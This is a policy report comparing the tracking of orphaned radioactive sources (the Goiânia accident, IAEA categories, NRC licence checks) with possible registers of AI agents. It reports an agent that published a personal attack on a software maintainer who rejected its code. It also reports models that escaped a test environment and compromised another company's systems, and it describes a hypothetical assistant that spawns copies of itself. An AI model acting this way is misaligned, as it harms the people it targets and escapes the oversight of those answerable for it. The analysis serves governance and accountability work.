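# What registries of radioactive sources teach about tracking AI agents

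## Sealed sources, AI agents and what it means to lose one

A sealed source is radioactive material permanently enclosed in a capsule that lets radiation out but keeps the material in. Hospitals, factories and research laboratories use tens of thousands of these sources. A stray source can kill people who don't know what they are holding, so many countries keep registers of the more dangerous kinds. Each source has a licensee, the person or organisation legally permitted to hold it and responsible for it. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on Protection and Security of Radiation Sources*, US records cover more than 77,000 of the riskiest sources, held by about 1,400 licensees.

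An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, accounts or websites. Some agents have turned up where nobody expected them, and registers of agents are still mostly proposals. Regulators of radioactive sources have dealt with lost, stolen and abandoned sources for decades. It is unclear how much of their practice would work for software, and finding out requires being clear about what it means to lose a source or an agent.

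### Why a small capsule can kill

Road builders use sealed sources in gauges that measure soil moisture, inspectors use them to photograph flaws in pipe welds, and drillers lower them into wells to map oil and gas. The National Academies' *Radioactive Source Uses, Risks, and Control* describes how hospitals use them to treat tumours from outside the body and to irradiate blood so that a transfusion does not set off a dangerous immune reaction. Sources differ enormously in strength, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ranks them from Category 1, the most dangerous, to Category 5.

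A strong caesium-137 source from a Brazilian cancer clinic killed four people. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), it held 93 grams of caesium chloride, about two tablespoons of the salt. In September 1987, about 50.9 trillion of its atoms were decaying every second. A person standing one metre from the unshielded source would have absorbed 4.56 gray per hour (a gray is one joule of radiation energy per kilogram of tissue). The four people who died had absorbed between 4.5 and a little over 6 gray, so an hour at one metre was enough to reach the bottom of that range. The dose rate is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so at ten centimetres it is roughly a hundred times higher, and tissue there absorbs the same dose in about 36 seconds.

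Waiting does not help much either, because caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years. In the sixteen years after the clinic acquired the source, it lost less than a third of its strength. A source like this can easily stay dangerous after the organisation that owns it has forgotten about it.

### The Goiânia accident

Goiânia, a state capital in central Brazil, had about a million people at the time. In June 1971 the National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN), the Brazilian regulator, approved the import of the caesium source for a private radiotherapy clinic there. The operating licence made a physicist and a physician jointly responsible, and they had to tell CNEN of any significant change. Around the end of 1985 the clinic moved. It took its cobalt-60 therapy machine but left the caesium machine behind during a dispute over who owned the contents of the building. Nobody properly notified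 CNEN. Most of the clinic was demolished, but the treatment rooms were left standing and derelict, and vagrants apparently used them. State health authorities were responsible for inspecting medical sites, and how far they did so varied from state to state.

For most of two years nothing happened. Then two men heard a rumour that the ruin held valuable equipment. By 13 September 1987 they had removed the machine's heavy steel-and-lead assembly, which held the source, and they took it home in a wheelbarrow. Both were vomiting that day. One went to a doctor on 15 September with a swollen hand, and the doctor diagnosed an allergic reaction to bad food.

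The other man kept working on the assembly under a mango tree in his garden. He pushed a screwdriver through the capsule's one-millimetre-thick window, scooped out some of the contents and tried to light them, thinking they might be gunpowder. On 18 September he sold the pieces to the manager of a junkyard. That night the manager saw the capsule glowing blue, thought it was pretty and might be valuable, and carried it into his house.

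From there the caesium spread through family and friends. Neighbours came to look. A visitor dug out fragments the size of rice grains and shared them with his brother, and several people daubed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. Two junkyard employees spent days removing lead from the assembly. The manager's brother took some fragments home and put them on the table during a meal, and his six-year-old daughter handled them as she ate. The manager's wife fell ill around 21 September, and a hospital sent her home with the same diagnosis, that it was caused by something she had eaten.

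She connected the sickness to the source. On 28 September she and an employee collected what remained of it from a second junkyard, which had since bought it. They took it by bus, in a bag, to the city's public health department, where she told a doctor that it was "killing her family". The doctor left the bag on his desk for a while, then grew uneasy and moved it to a chair in the courtyard. At the Tropical Diseases Hospital, where several of the sick had already gone, another doctor had begun to suspect that their skin lesions were radiation burns. He contacted a colleague who had heard separately about the bag, and through the state environment department they found a medical physicist who happened to be visiting the city.

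The next morning the physicist borrowed a radiation meter from an office that prospected for uranium. He switched it on some distance from the health department, and it read full scale whichever way he pointed it. He assumed it was broken and went back for another. He arrived with the second meter at 10:20, just in time to persuade the fire brigade not to throw the source into a river. He had the building evacuated, then the first junkyard and its neighbours. State officials took some persuading. By three in the afternoon someone had reached CNEN's emergency co-ordinator, who contacted the clinic's licensed physicist and physician and tentatively traced the source to them.

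The manager's wife, the two employees and the little girl died within four weeks of entering hospital. Another 28 people suffered radiation burns. The authorities screened about 112,000 people, many of them at the city's Olympic stadium, and found 249 with contamination on or in their bodies. They evacuated 200 people from 41 houses and demolished seven. The clean-up produced 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste, but by the best estimate roughly a seventh of the original radioactivity was still unaccounted for.

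Much of this happened because caesium chloride dissolves and scatters easily, and because it glowed. The IAEA compares the accident with a very similar one in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, in 1983, which involved cobalt-60 and caused little contamination and no deaths.

The paperwork matters more for registers, though. CNEN had approved the source's import and knew who was responsible for it. Once a physicist with a meter had established that there was a source, the licence led to two names within hours, although the source's serial number was still unknown a year later. But the licence didn't make anybody check on the source during the months when the machine stood in a ruin. It depended on the licensee to report the change, and the licensee had stopped paying attention.

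### Two definitions of an orphan source

Regulators call such an item an orphan source. The standard definition comes from the IAEA's Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, a legally non-binding instrument that the IAEA's board approved in September 2003. The text that went to the board, in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear, Radiation and Transport Safety* (2003), defines an orphan source as one "which is not under regulatory control", either because it never was or because someone abandoned, lost, misplaced or stole it, or transferred it without proper authorisation.

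The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Orphan Sources* lists several conditions, any one of which makes a source an orphan. The first, which is close to the IAEA's idea, is that the source is uncontrolled and someone has to remove it to protect the public. Others cover a licensee who has no safe way to dispose of a source, and a person, such as a scrap dealer, who has ended up with one without a licence and without wanting it. The second condition, the most relevant here, covers a source, "controlled or uncontrolled", for which "a responsible party cannot be readily identified".

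So under the US definition, a source can be an orphan even in a locked room at a known address. Suppose the firm that owned a gauge has dissolved, and the landlord who has the key doesn't know whom to call. The gauge is an orphan under the NRC's wording because no one is responsible for it, but under the IAEA's wording one could argue about whether it has left regulatory control.

The American test is also the one that transfers to AI agents. The IAEA's test depends on whether an item is under a system of control. Hardly any agent has ever been under one, so nearly every agent would count as an orphan and the word would be useless. But one can check case by case whether an agent has an identifiable responsible party. An orphaned agent is therefore a running agent that no identifiable operator supervises or answers for.

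### The parts of an AI agent

A sealed source is a single object, while an agent is made up of several components that work together and may be in different places or belong to different people.

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which on its own can only take in text and produce text. The controlling software, an ordinary program, sends the model a task and a description of the situation, reads the reply, carries out whatever action the reply calls for, and sends back the result. It repeats this until the task is finished or something stops it. It acts through tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email program. Many tools work only with a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that proves control of an account or grants access to a service. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares a plain language model to a "copilot", which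 produces content on request, and an agent to an "autopilot", which can plan and act towards a goal with limited human oversight.

An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, memory and permissions. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the instance and sets its task. The developer is the organisation that made the model or the agent product, and is often not the operator.

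The parts are easy to see in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly after its release in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, and Krebs on Security (2026) notes that this kind of assistant can have access to files and online services. United Nations University's *the lobster in the machine* explains that, by default, the software reads a checklist every 30 minutes and decides whether anything needs doing, and that incoming messages or scheduled jobs can also trigger it. Its memory is a set of plain text files on the user's disk. The model can be a commercial one running in a company's data centre or a free one running on the user's computer, and the user can swap one for another.

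### Where an agent is

A sealed source is in one place, even if nobody knows where, but the question of where an AI agent is has at least four right answers. A case from February 2026 shows all of them.

A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. As Willison (2026) reported at the time, the account responded with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh personally. The agent behind the account was called MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw. Shambaugh reconstructed its activity in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and found a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, with the attack published eight hours in. Nobody had claimed the agent, and it was still sending code to other projects. Shambaugh asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this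 one was theirs.

The operator did eventually come forward, anonymously. By the operator's account, in a later post in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* series, the agent ran on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so that no single company saw everything it did. Nobody can verify this. Shambaugh himself gave 75% to the agent having written the attack without direction, 20% to the operator having directed or approved it, and 5% to there having been no agent at all. Taking the account at face value, the four locations look like this:

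| Location | What is there | In the MJ Rathbun case | Who could act there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers running the model | The computation behind each decision | Data centres of several model providers | Each provider, for its own model only |
| Machine running the controlling software | The loop, the memory files, the stored credentials | A virtual machine at an undisclosed place | The operator, or whoever hosts the machine |
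| Accounts the agent uses | Its public name and history | A GitHub account and a blog | The platform |
| Sites it acts on | The effects on other people | Matplotlib and other software projects | The people who run each project |

In this case GitHub hosted both the agent's account and the projects it acted on, which made the trail easier to follow. Another agent's trail could involve four companies and four legal systems, for example if an operator in Portugal rented a machine in Singapore, called a model that runs in Ohio and acted on a website in Brazil. Even the first row of the table is less definite than it looks, because, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs*, a single conversation with a language model can jump between computing chips on different continents.

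The rows also differ in what a shutdown would achieve. If one provider had cut MJ Rathbun off, the operator could have switched to another provider's model. If GitHub had closed the account, the agent would have lost its name and access there but kept its memory. Only the second row contains what keeps the agent running, and nobody outside could find it.

Perhaps the deepest difference is that copying an agent's files leaves the original running, whereas a source that is moved is no longer where it was. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and brings in other companies' models to help. Three months later, the FBI comes to ask about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents have ceased to exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the access. Arbel and colleagues call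 the task of tying each action to a human "thin" identity, and the harder task of telling the agents themselves apart "thick" identity. Thin identity is very nearly the NRC's question about a responsible party. They add that people who create or use agents risk liability for them and so, other things being equal, will prefer agents that are hard to trace back to them. Licensed sources present a weaker version of this problem.

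### Four ways to lose control

The IAEA's definition combines several conditions. For a register, it helps to separate four of them, because different people are in a position to notice each one.

A holder can lose an item. The IAEA's *Radiation sources* lists a lost radiography source in Mexico City in 1962 among the fatal accidents up to 1987. The nearest equivalent for agents is probably the OpenAI agents that researchers found on more than a dozen obscure websites, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*.

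Both a sealed source and an AI agent can be stolen. *Nuclear Security Interface Considerations for Regaining Control* (Harris, Petoskey and colleagues, 2021) treats the disappearance of equipment containing a source from the back of a work truck as a common event. For agents, the example has to be hypothetical. An intruder could copy an operator's memory files and credentials and start the agent up elsewhere. The truck's owner can see that the equipment is gone, but the agent's operator may notice nothing because the original is still there and still working.

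A source can be abandoned, as the caesium machine was. The equivalent for agents is a scheduled job that keeps running after the reason for it has gone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes an agent as an instruction that keeps running after the person who gave it has moved on, because the software stores the instruction but not its purpose. It cites a survey in which only one organisation in five had a process for retiring agents. A seller of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figure is rough, but even if the true share were twice as high, most organisations would have no such process.

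A source can also be lost because nobody ever registered it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, counts 28 countries, plus Taiwan, that have no regulatory body for radioactive sources, so a source there may never have been registered. Being unregistered is close to normal for agents. In the same vendor survey, 82% of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) reports that most organisations lack both a complete inventory of their agents' identities and a clear owner for them.

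These conditions can follow one another. The IAEA's list of fatal accidents records the Goiânia source as stolen, and two men did take it, but the clinic had abandoned it long before. An item can also look orphaned from outside without meeting any of the four conditions. MJ Rathbun's operator could reach the agent the whole time and left it running for six days after the attack, but to everyone else the agent appeared to have no responsible party.

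A holder who has lost a source, or had one stolen, can usually discover that it is missing and has some reason to report it. A holder who has abandoned a source knows where it is and may prefer not to report it. If a source was never registered, there may be nobody who would notice its loss. Losses of AI agents are more likely to go unreported, because a thief can copy an agent and leave the original in place.

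### Other models for an agent register

The comparison between registries of radioactive sources and the tracking of AI agents is this report's own and appears to be new. People who propose registers for agents have mostly drawn on company law and banking. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reviews several such proposals, including agent identifiers comparable to business registrations, which Kolt discusses, and a tiered registration regime that Werbach models on corporate law. Arbel and colleagues liken thin identity to the "know your customer" rules that tie bank transactions to identifiable people. They go further and propose that agents act through a new kind of corporation with human owners on record. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes an inventory, kept inside the firm, that lists each agent's owner, purpose, access rights and next review date.

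These are reasonable places to look, and they may well be better than anything in radiation protection for establishing who is responsible for an agent. But a company register records who stands behind a business and was never meant to help find one that has gone missing. Regulators of radioactive sources have had to plan for losses, with rules for reporting them, detectors at scrapyards and borders, and crews to collect the sources that are found.

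## Deciding which items are dangerous enough to track

Planning for losses is expensive, so regulators first decide which sources justify it. The same amount of radioactivity does far more damage in some materials than in others. The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, a 2005 guide, therefore gives each material a D value, the activity above which an uncontrolled source could cause severe injury. Activity is the number of atoms that decay each second, and the IAEA measures it in terabecquerels (TBq), or trillions of decays per second. The D value is 0.1 TBq for caesium-137 and 2,000 TBq for tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen, so a tritium source has to be 20,000 times as active as a caesium-137 source to be equally dangerous.

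### From injuries to categories

The IAEA set the D value for each radioactive material by calculating how much activity would deliver a damaging dose in two groups of scenarios. In the first group, somebody holds an unshielded source for an hour, carries it in a pocket for ten hours, or spends days or weeks in the same room as it. In the second, a fire, an explosion or a person scatters the material, and people breathe it in, swallow it or get it on their skin. One damaging dose is 1 gray to the bone marrow within two days, which can threaten life. Another is 25 gray at a depth of one centimetre in the hand, which kills tissue and leaves a permanent injury. The D value is the lower of the figures from the two groups.

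Dividing a source's activity, A, by the D value of its material gives a ratio that places it in one of five categories:

| Category | A/D | Typical equipment | Being close to the unshielded source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Radiotherapy machines, irradiators | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Industrial radiography | Possibly fatal within hours to days |
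| 3 | 1 to 10 | Well-logging gauges | Possibly but improbably fatal within days to weeks |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Weaker industrial gauges | Permanent injury very unlikely |
| 5 | Below 0.01, but above the exemption level | X-ray fluorescence devices | No permanent injury |

These lines come only partly from calculation. The line at 1 follows from the definition of D, and the line at 10 is there because a source ten times as strong as D can threaten a life fairly quickly. But those two lines left some very strong sources, such as the nuclear batteries that power remote equipment, in the same group as much weaker hospital sources. The IAEA's experts added a line at 1,000 to separate them. They based that line and the one at 0.01 on professional judgement and the record of past accidents.

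The IAEA also moved some types of equipment into a higher category than their ratio implied. Some nuclear batteries have a Category 2 ratio, but the IAEA puts all of them in Category 1, partly because they tend to sit unsupervised in remote places. It raised some radiography sources from Category 3 to Category 2 because industrial radiography has had so many accidents. It left out economic damage because nobody had a method for comparing it between countries. The D values also exclude cancers that appear years later.

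### Three sources worked through

The Goiânia source had an activity of about 50.9 TBq. Dividing that by 0.1 gives 509, which puts the source in Category 2. But the IAEA assigns radiotherapy machines to Category 1 as a type, so a regulator who knew where the capsule came from would put it in Category 1. A customs officer who found it loose in a container could categorize it only by the ratio.

The capsule lost in Western Australia in 2023 also contained caesium-137, but only about 0.019 TBq. Its ratio is 0.19, so it belongs in Category 4. The United States starts tracking caesium sources at 1 TBq, about 53 times the capsule's activity.

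Time matters more for iridium-192, which inspectors use to photograph welds. A source of 3.7 TBq has a ratio of 46 (D is 0.08 TBq), so it starts in Category 2. If T is the half-life, the activity after a time t is

A(t) = A(0) × 2^(−t/T)

Anyone can calculate, on the day a source leaves the factory, when it will decay to a given threshold. Iridium-192 has a half-life of 73.8 days and a US tracking threshold of 0.8 TBq, so a 3.7 TBq source reaches the threshold after 73.8 × log₂(3.7/0.8), or about 163 days. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the National Source Tracking System*, the US register then changes the source's status automatically but keeps its data. The source is still at ten times its D value on that day and takes another 245 days to fall to D. By the same formula, the Goiânia source would have stayed above the US threshold for about 171 years.

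### Why the United States stops at Category 2

The US register, the National Source Tracking System (NSTS), grew out of a fear of terrorism. According to the NRC's final rule in the Federal Register, the NRC and the Department of Energy studied in 2003 which materials would cause most concern in a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material, and recommended tracking sources above certain quantities. Those quantities were close to the IAEA's Category 2 levels, so the NRC adopted the IAEA's numbers to keep US and international practice in line. The IAEA's Code of Conduct recommended that national registers include at least Categories 1 and 2. In 2005 Congress required tracking for both and allowed the NRC to add other materials. The NRC says about 1,300 licensees began reporting in January 2009.

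By then the NRC was already considering Category 3. In 2007 undercover auditors had placed orders that, as the NRC later acknowledged, would have added up to a Category 3 quantity. The NRC's *No NSTS expansion at this time* describes an April 2008 proposal to expand the register and a June 2009 staff recommendation to include Category 3. The commissioners split two to two, according to the Federal Register (2017), and the expansion failed.

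The staff's first argument, as listed by Baran (2016) in *Proposed Staff Re-Evaluation of Category 3 Source Accountability*, was that someone could collect enough Category 3 sources to amount to Category 2. The IAEA has a formula for sources kept close together, in which a regulator can divide each source's activity by its D value and add the results. Suppose a storeroom holds a caesium source of 0.6 TBq, with a ratio of 6, and an iridium source of 0.4 TBq, with a ratio of 5. The ratios add up to 11, which puts the two sources together in Category 2. US security guidance uses the same kind of addition. A version from North Carolina's health department, NCDHHS, tells licensees to add up sources stored together when working out which ones need extra protection. But the NSTS counts each source separately, so neither source in the storeroom would appear in it.

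In 2016, after a second undercover test, NRC Commissioner Baran asked for a new study. His colleagues agreed to the study but doubted that there was a problem. *Chairman Burns' Comments on COMJMB-16-0001* (Burns, 2016) attributes the auditors' success to one official in one state who had not followed existing guidance. Commissioner Kristine Svinicki, whose vote the NRC published with Burns's, objected to the aggregation argument. She pointed out that it applies to every scheme with graded requirements, and said that this alone does not make such schemes invalid.

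She was right that the problem would reappear wherever the NRC drew the line, but the line's position affects how many sources somebody has to collect to reach Category 2. Two Category 3 sources can be enough, while it takes at least eleven Category 4 sources, and usually far more.

*Re-evaluation of Category 3 Source Security and Accountability* (McCree, 2017) recommended against expanding the NSTS to Category 3 sources. It reported that NRC staff knew of no licensee who had built up a Category 2 quantity from Category 3 sources for malicious purposes, and that intelligence about threats did not justify the cost. Licensees also have until the end of the next business day to report a transfer, so the NSTS would show a suspicious build-up only after the last source had changed hands. The staff considered and rejected a redesign in which licensees would report before shipping and the software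 would count the pending shipment against the buyer's legal limit.

The commissioners accepted most of this in December 2021. They decided to keep Category 3 sources out of the NSTS but wanted anyone transferring one to verify the recipient's licence with the regulator or through its database (Vietti-Cook, 2021, *Staff Requirements*). In March 2024 they failed to reach a decision on the rule that would have required this, and a notice in the Federal Register (2024) ended the effort.

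The NRC has since moved towards lighter checks. Its proposed rule from April, *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), would end the requirement to verify every week that Category 2 material is still there. The NRC argues that people use many of these sources daily and would notice a loss. This argument is slightly odd because using a source already counts as verifying it under the existing rule. The weekly check matters most for sources that nobody is using, such as the one in the Goiânia machine.

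### What could play the part of A/D for agents

The ratio is useful because A describes the individual source, D ties it to a particular injury, and the ratio changes on a known schedule. Lawmakers have so far sorted AI systems mainly by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

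The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of computing power, valued at the prevailing US cloud price. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July, and it went to committee as H.R. 9917, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

Compute is a property of the model, so all the agents that run on one model get the same score, whether they sort holiday photographs or pay a company's staff. Knowing only the compute is a bit like knowing that a capsule contains caesium but not how much. A threshold set in dollars also depends on prices. If officials apply current prices, a model that would cost $150 million to train today would fall below the threshold once cloud prices had dropped by more than a third. It would drop out of tracking, as iridium sources drop out of the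 NSTS when they decay, but it would be as capable as before.

The bill would cover a company only if it met a compute test, offered the technology to third parties and, together with its affiliates, had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. California's law also uses a $500 million revenue threshold for the largest developers, and AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, a secondhand source, reports the same figure for another federal draft.

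Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford to comply, but a poor guide to danger. A radioactive source is strongest when new, but a new AI product has no revenue from the previous year, so the bill's definition, read literally, would miss it in its first year. The definition would also miss any model still in internal testing. Reading "technology" as a whole product line would help officials cover new products, but the testing gap would remain. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face.

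The bill is meant to ensure that large companies can shut down their models, not to register agents. It would almost certainly not cover the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer in a blog post, but it might cover the companies whose models the agent used.

Autonomy, or how long an agent acts before a person checks on it, is at least a property of the individual agent. But an agent could run unsupervised for a month and do little harm if it could only read public web pages. An agent that asks a manager to approve every payment could still ruin the firm if the manager approved them without reading them. Autonomy seems to work best as a reason to move an agent up a category after another criterion has placed it, which is how remoteness works for nuclear batteries.

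The most promising candidate for that is the agent's permissions: which accounts it can enter, what it can change there and how much it can spend. One could set a D value for them as the IAEA does, by choosing an injury and a scenario and calculating how much access would cause that injury. The injury could come from the *AI Kill Switch Act*, whose definition of a serious incident includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. The scenario could be an agent that misbehaves for ten hours before anybody notices. If the agent can only make payments of up to $1,000 an hour, it can lose at most $10,000, so its ratio to the $100 million threshold is 0.0001.

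Even in this invented example, which is about as easy as they come, it is hard to decide where to set D. The IAEA bases its D value on harm on the scale of one person's ruined hand, while $100 million is a national disaster. If D were set that high, nothing like MJ Rathbun would ever count, but if it were set at one household's savings, a large share of office software might. For many permissions, nobody could do the calculation. The right to publish a new version of a software library, for example, may be harmless, or it may affect every company that installs it.

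The number of instances matters too, since an agent can start copies of itself. The IAEA can add up ratios because two capsules side by side give roughly the sum of their separate doses, but for agents, addition can overestimate or underestimate the danger. Ten copies that share one payment account with a daily limit can't spend more than a single copy could. But if one agent can read confidential files and not send anything out, and another can send messages and not open the files, together they could leak the files as long as they can communicate, even if they run in different places.

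Svinicki's reply to the aggregation argument is weaker for AI agents. Anyone collecting Category 3 sources has to get each one from somebody, and the NRC staff could cite years of experience in which no licensee had collected them for malicious purposes. But an operator can start another copy of an agent in seconds, paying only for the computing time.

### Measuring permissions when someone grants them

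A radioactive source decays at a known rate, but an agent's danger follows no predictable schedule. A new credential or tool can make a harmless agent dangerous within seconds. When a provider updates a model, every agent running on it changes, possibly without the operators noticing. The danger can also fall abruptly, for instance when a password expires. The *AI Kill Switch Act* makes some allowance for change by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that, but an operator can rebuild an agent in an afternoon.

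Most of an agent's permissions come from an identifiable party, such as a bank, an employer or an online platform, which knows what it is granting and when. That party could measure each permission when granting it, so nobody would have to predict it in advance. The redesign that NRC staff rejected for Category 3 sources would work well here. Before issuing a credential, the issuer's software would add it to what the agent already holds and refuse the request if the total exceeded a set limit. The cost objection is probably weaker for software, because the issuer has to process each request anyway. An issuer can also give every credential an expiry date, so that permissions lapse unless someone renews them.

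This would work for a permission that is dangerous by itself, such as unlimited authority over a company's bank account. It would work much less well for permissions that are dangerous only in combination. The bank doesn't know what the email provider has granted, and neither knows which model the operator will be using next month. An agent may also use credentials that nobody meant to give it, so any total based on recorded grants is a minimum. A first register of agents would therefore probably have the same gap as the NSTS. It would list individually dangerous permissions but miss combinations of small ones. That gap would matter more for agents, because small permissions are much easier to collect than radioactive sources.

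## Controlling who can obtain one

A regulator can start tracking a source only once it knows who has it, and the easiest time to find out is when somebody buys it. This works because few organisations can make radioactive material in useful amounts, so anyone who wants a strong source has to get it from one of them or from somebody who already has one. Cobalt-60, which hospitals use to treat cancer and manufacturers use to sterilise medical equipment, comes from 20 reactors in five countries, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Experts talk on developing the isotope supply chain* (2025). Only two reactors, one American and one Russian, make californium-252, a neutron emitter that helps start up nuclear reactors.

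Some buyers also have to return regularly, because iridium-192 decays so fast that radiographers replace their sources every three to four months. The National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021) reports that about 97% of US transactions in Category 1 and 2 sources involve iridium. A supplier who deals with the same firm several times a year has regular chances to notice changes, whereas the seller of a longer-lived caesium source may never hear from the buyer again.

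### How a lawful purchase works

An American buyer first needs a licence, either specific or general, from the NRC or from one of the 40 "agreement states", which have taken over most of this work. A specific licence goes to a named applicant who has satisfied the regulator, and it limits what the holder may possess. A general licence is written into the regulations, so the user doesn't apply for it, but the device has to come from a distributor with a specific licence. The National Academies counted 19,300 specific licences and 31,000 holders of generally licensed devices, most of whom have items such as self-luminous exit signs. Category 1 and 2 material always requires a specific licence.

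Suppose a hospital with such a licence wants a Category 1 cobalt source for a radiotherapy machine. The NRC's *Conceptual Overview of the License Verification Process* and the NRC's *Additional requirements for transfer of category 1 and category 2 quantities* (2013) together give the following sequence:

1. The hospital orders the source and sends the supplier a copy of its licence.
2. The supplier enters details from the copy into the NRC's License Verification System.
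3. The system fetches the official licence from a separate licensing database and displays it, so that the supplier can read the hospital's possession limit.
4. The system looks up the hospital's holdings in the NSTS. If the hospital is already over its limit, a message tells the supplier to contact the regulator.
5. The supplier confirms that the licence covers this type, form and quantity of material. For Category 1, the supplier also confirms that the hospital may receive it at the delivery address.
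6. The supplier marks the check as complete, sends the source and keeps the paperwork for three years.

A supplier can also ask the authority that issued the licence, and the NRC's *Manual License Verification Procedure* offers a help desk for checks outside the software. In an emergency, a supplier who can't reach anyone may accept the buyer's written statement but must confirm it by the end of the next business day.

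In all of these routes except the emergency one, the supplier relies on the regulator's record of the licence. For Category 3 and below, the law requires much less. Under eCFR's *Transfer of byproduct material*, a rule last amended in 1978, a seller may read the buyer's copy of its licence or accept its written statement that it has one. The seller may check with the regulator but doesn't have to. The sale doesn't create a central record either. GAO's *High-Risk Radioactive Material* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that the NRC can't easily determine how many Category 3 to 5 sources exist or where they are.

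A seller needs an export licence to supply a customer abroad. The IAEA adopted guidance in 2004 to make such controls consistent between countries, and 137 states had committed to it by May 2024, according to the IAEA's *Import and Export of Radioactive Sources* (2024). Like the Code of Conduct it supplements, the guidance is not legally binding. NTI counts 28 countries with no regulator for radioactive sources, where an exporter may find nobody who can confirm whether a buyer is legitimate.

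These checks also depend on the seller knowing what it is selling. Anyone who holds a source can become a supplier, including an institution that no longer keeps track of what it has stored. In February 2010 Delhi University auctioned off to scrap dealers a research irradiator that it had bought in 1968 and had not used since 1985. The auction broke India's radiation rules. The scrap workers did not know the machine was dangerous and took its cobalt source apart. The National Academies recount that seven people received substantial doses and one of them died.

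### Three undercover tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested the American controls undercover three times.

The first test followed a 2003 GAO warning that weak licensing could let terrorists obtain radioactive material. A congressional subcommittee wanted to know whether the NRC had done enough in response, and GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) concluded that it had not. According to *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC’s Materials Licensing Program* (Woodward, 2017), investigators used two fictitious companies and obtained one genuine licence. They then secured agreements to buy devices that together held a dangerous quantity of material. The NRC suspended its licensing programme on 1 June 2007. Eleven days later it issued guidance that generally required an official to visit or meet a new applicant before granting a licence.

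The second test, in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), examined whether regulators now gave licences only to legitimate organisations. GAO applied for three licences, each for a Category 3 source. In two cases, the officials who visited asked enough questions to stop the application. In the third, the official accepted GAO's assurances and the regulator granted a licence. GAO then obtained commitments to sell it several Category 3 quantities that added up to Category 2. The NRC gave officials more training and in 2019 revised its guidance to require an in-person visit to every unknown applicant, with questions about security. The two refusals suggest that visits work when officials take them seriously, but three applications are too few to show how often visits fail.

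The third test, reported in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), examined whether the verification system could stop somebody from using a forged or altered licence to buy high-risk material from a vendor. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, GAO tried to order three Category 3 sources. Two orders, placed with different American vendors, succeeded. The third order failed because the fraud was detected. GAO refused both deliveries, and the material went back to the vendors.

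The NRC responded by reminding licensees of the existing rules. The Category 3 verification rule was supposed to be the lasting fix, but it failed in March 2024 when the commissioners split two to two, according to GAO. GAO had recorded no further action on it by March 2026. The NRC also planned to make licences harder to forge by adding security features, but it postponed that work and now expects to finish early in 2027.

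By 2022 the NRC had spent fifteen years improving how regulators grant licences, but better licensing does little to stop a buyer who deceives the seller. GAO says its orders succeeded because they were too small to fall under the stricter controls on larger quantities. None of the three tests involved a direct order for a Category 1 or 2 source, so they provide little evidence of how well the official check works where the law requires it.

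GAO and the NRC's staff also disagree about how much this matters. GAO says a Category 3 quantity in a dirty bomb could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the staff concluded in 2017 that the threat didn't justify the cost of tighter rules. The staff may be right about the threat, but having to check with the regulator before a sale is a small burden compared with providing guards and alarms. Most of the work would probably fall on the agreement states. They don't have to put their Category 3 licences into the NRC's database, so they would have to either add them or handle the checks by phone.

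Current proposals would loosen some controls and keep others. The changes listed in the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026) would not alter licence verification for Categories 1 and 2. The final version is planned for 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). A second proposal, from May, would let some users, including firms with portable gauges, register and pay a fee instead of applying for a specific licence. They would still face inspections and limits on their holdings, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *Material Changes* (2026). Registration is probably a more realistic model for AI agents than a full licence, because a regulator could hardly visit everyone who wants to run an agent.

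### The suppliers of an AI agent

People generally don't need a licence to run an AI agent, so a seller has none to verify, but it can still ask who the customer is. An agent depends on up to three kinds of supplier: a company that sells access to a model, a company that hosts the software that controls the agent, and a payment service.

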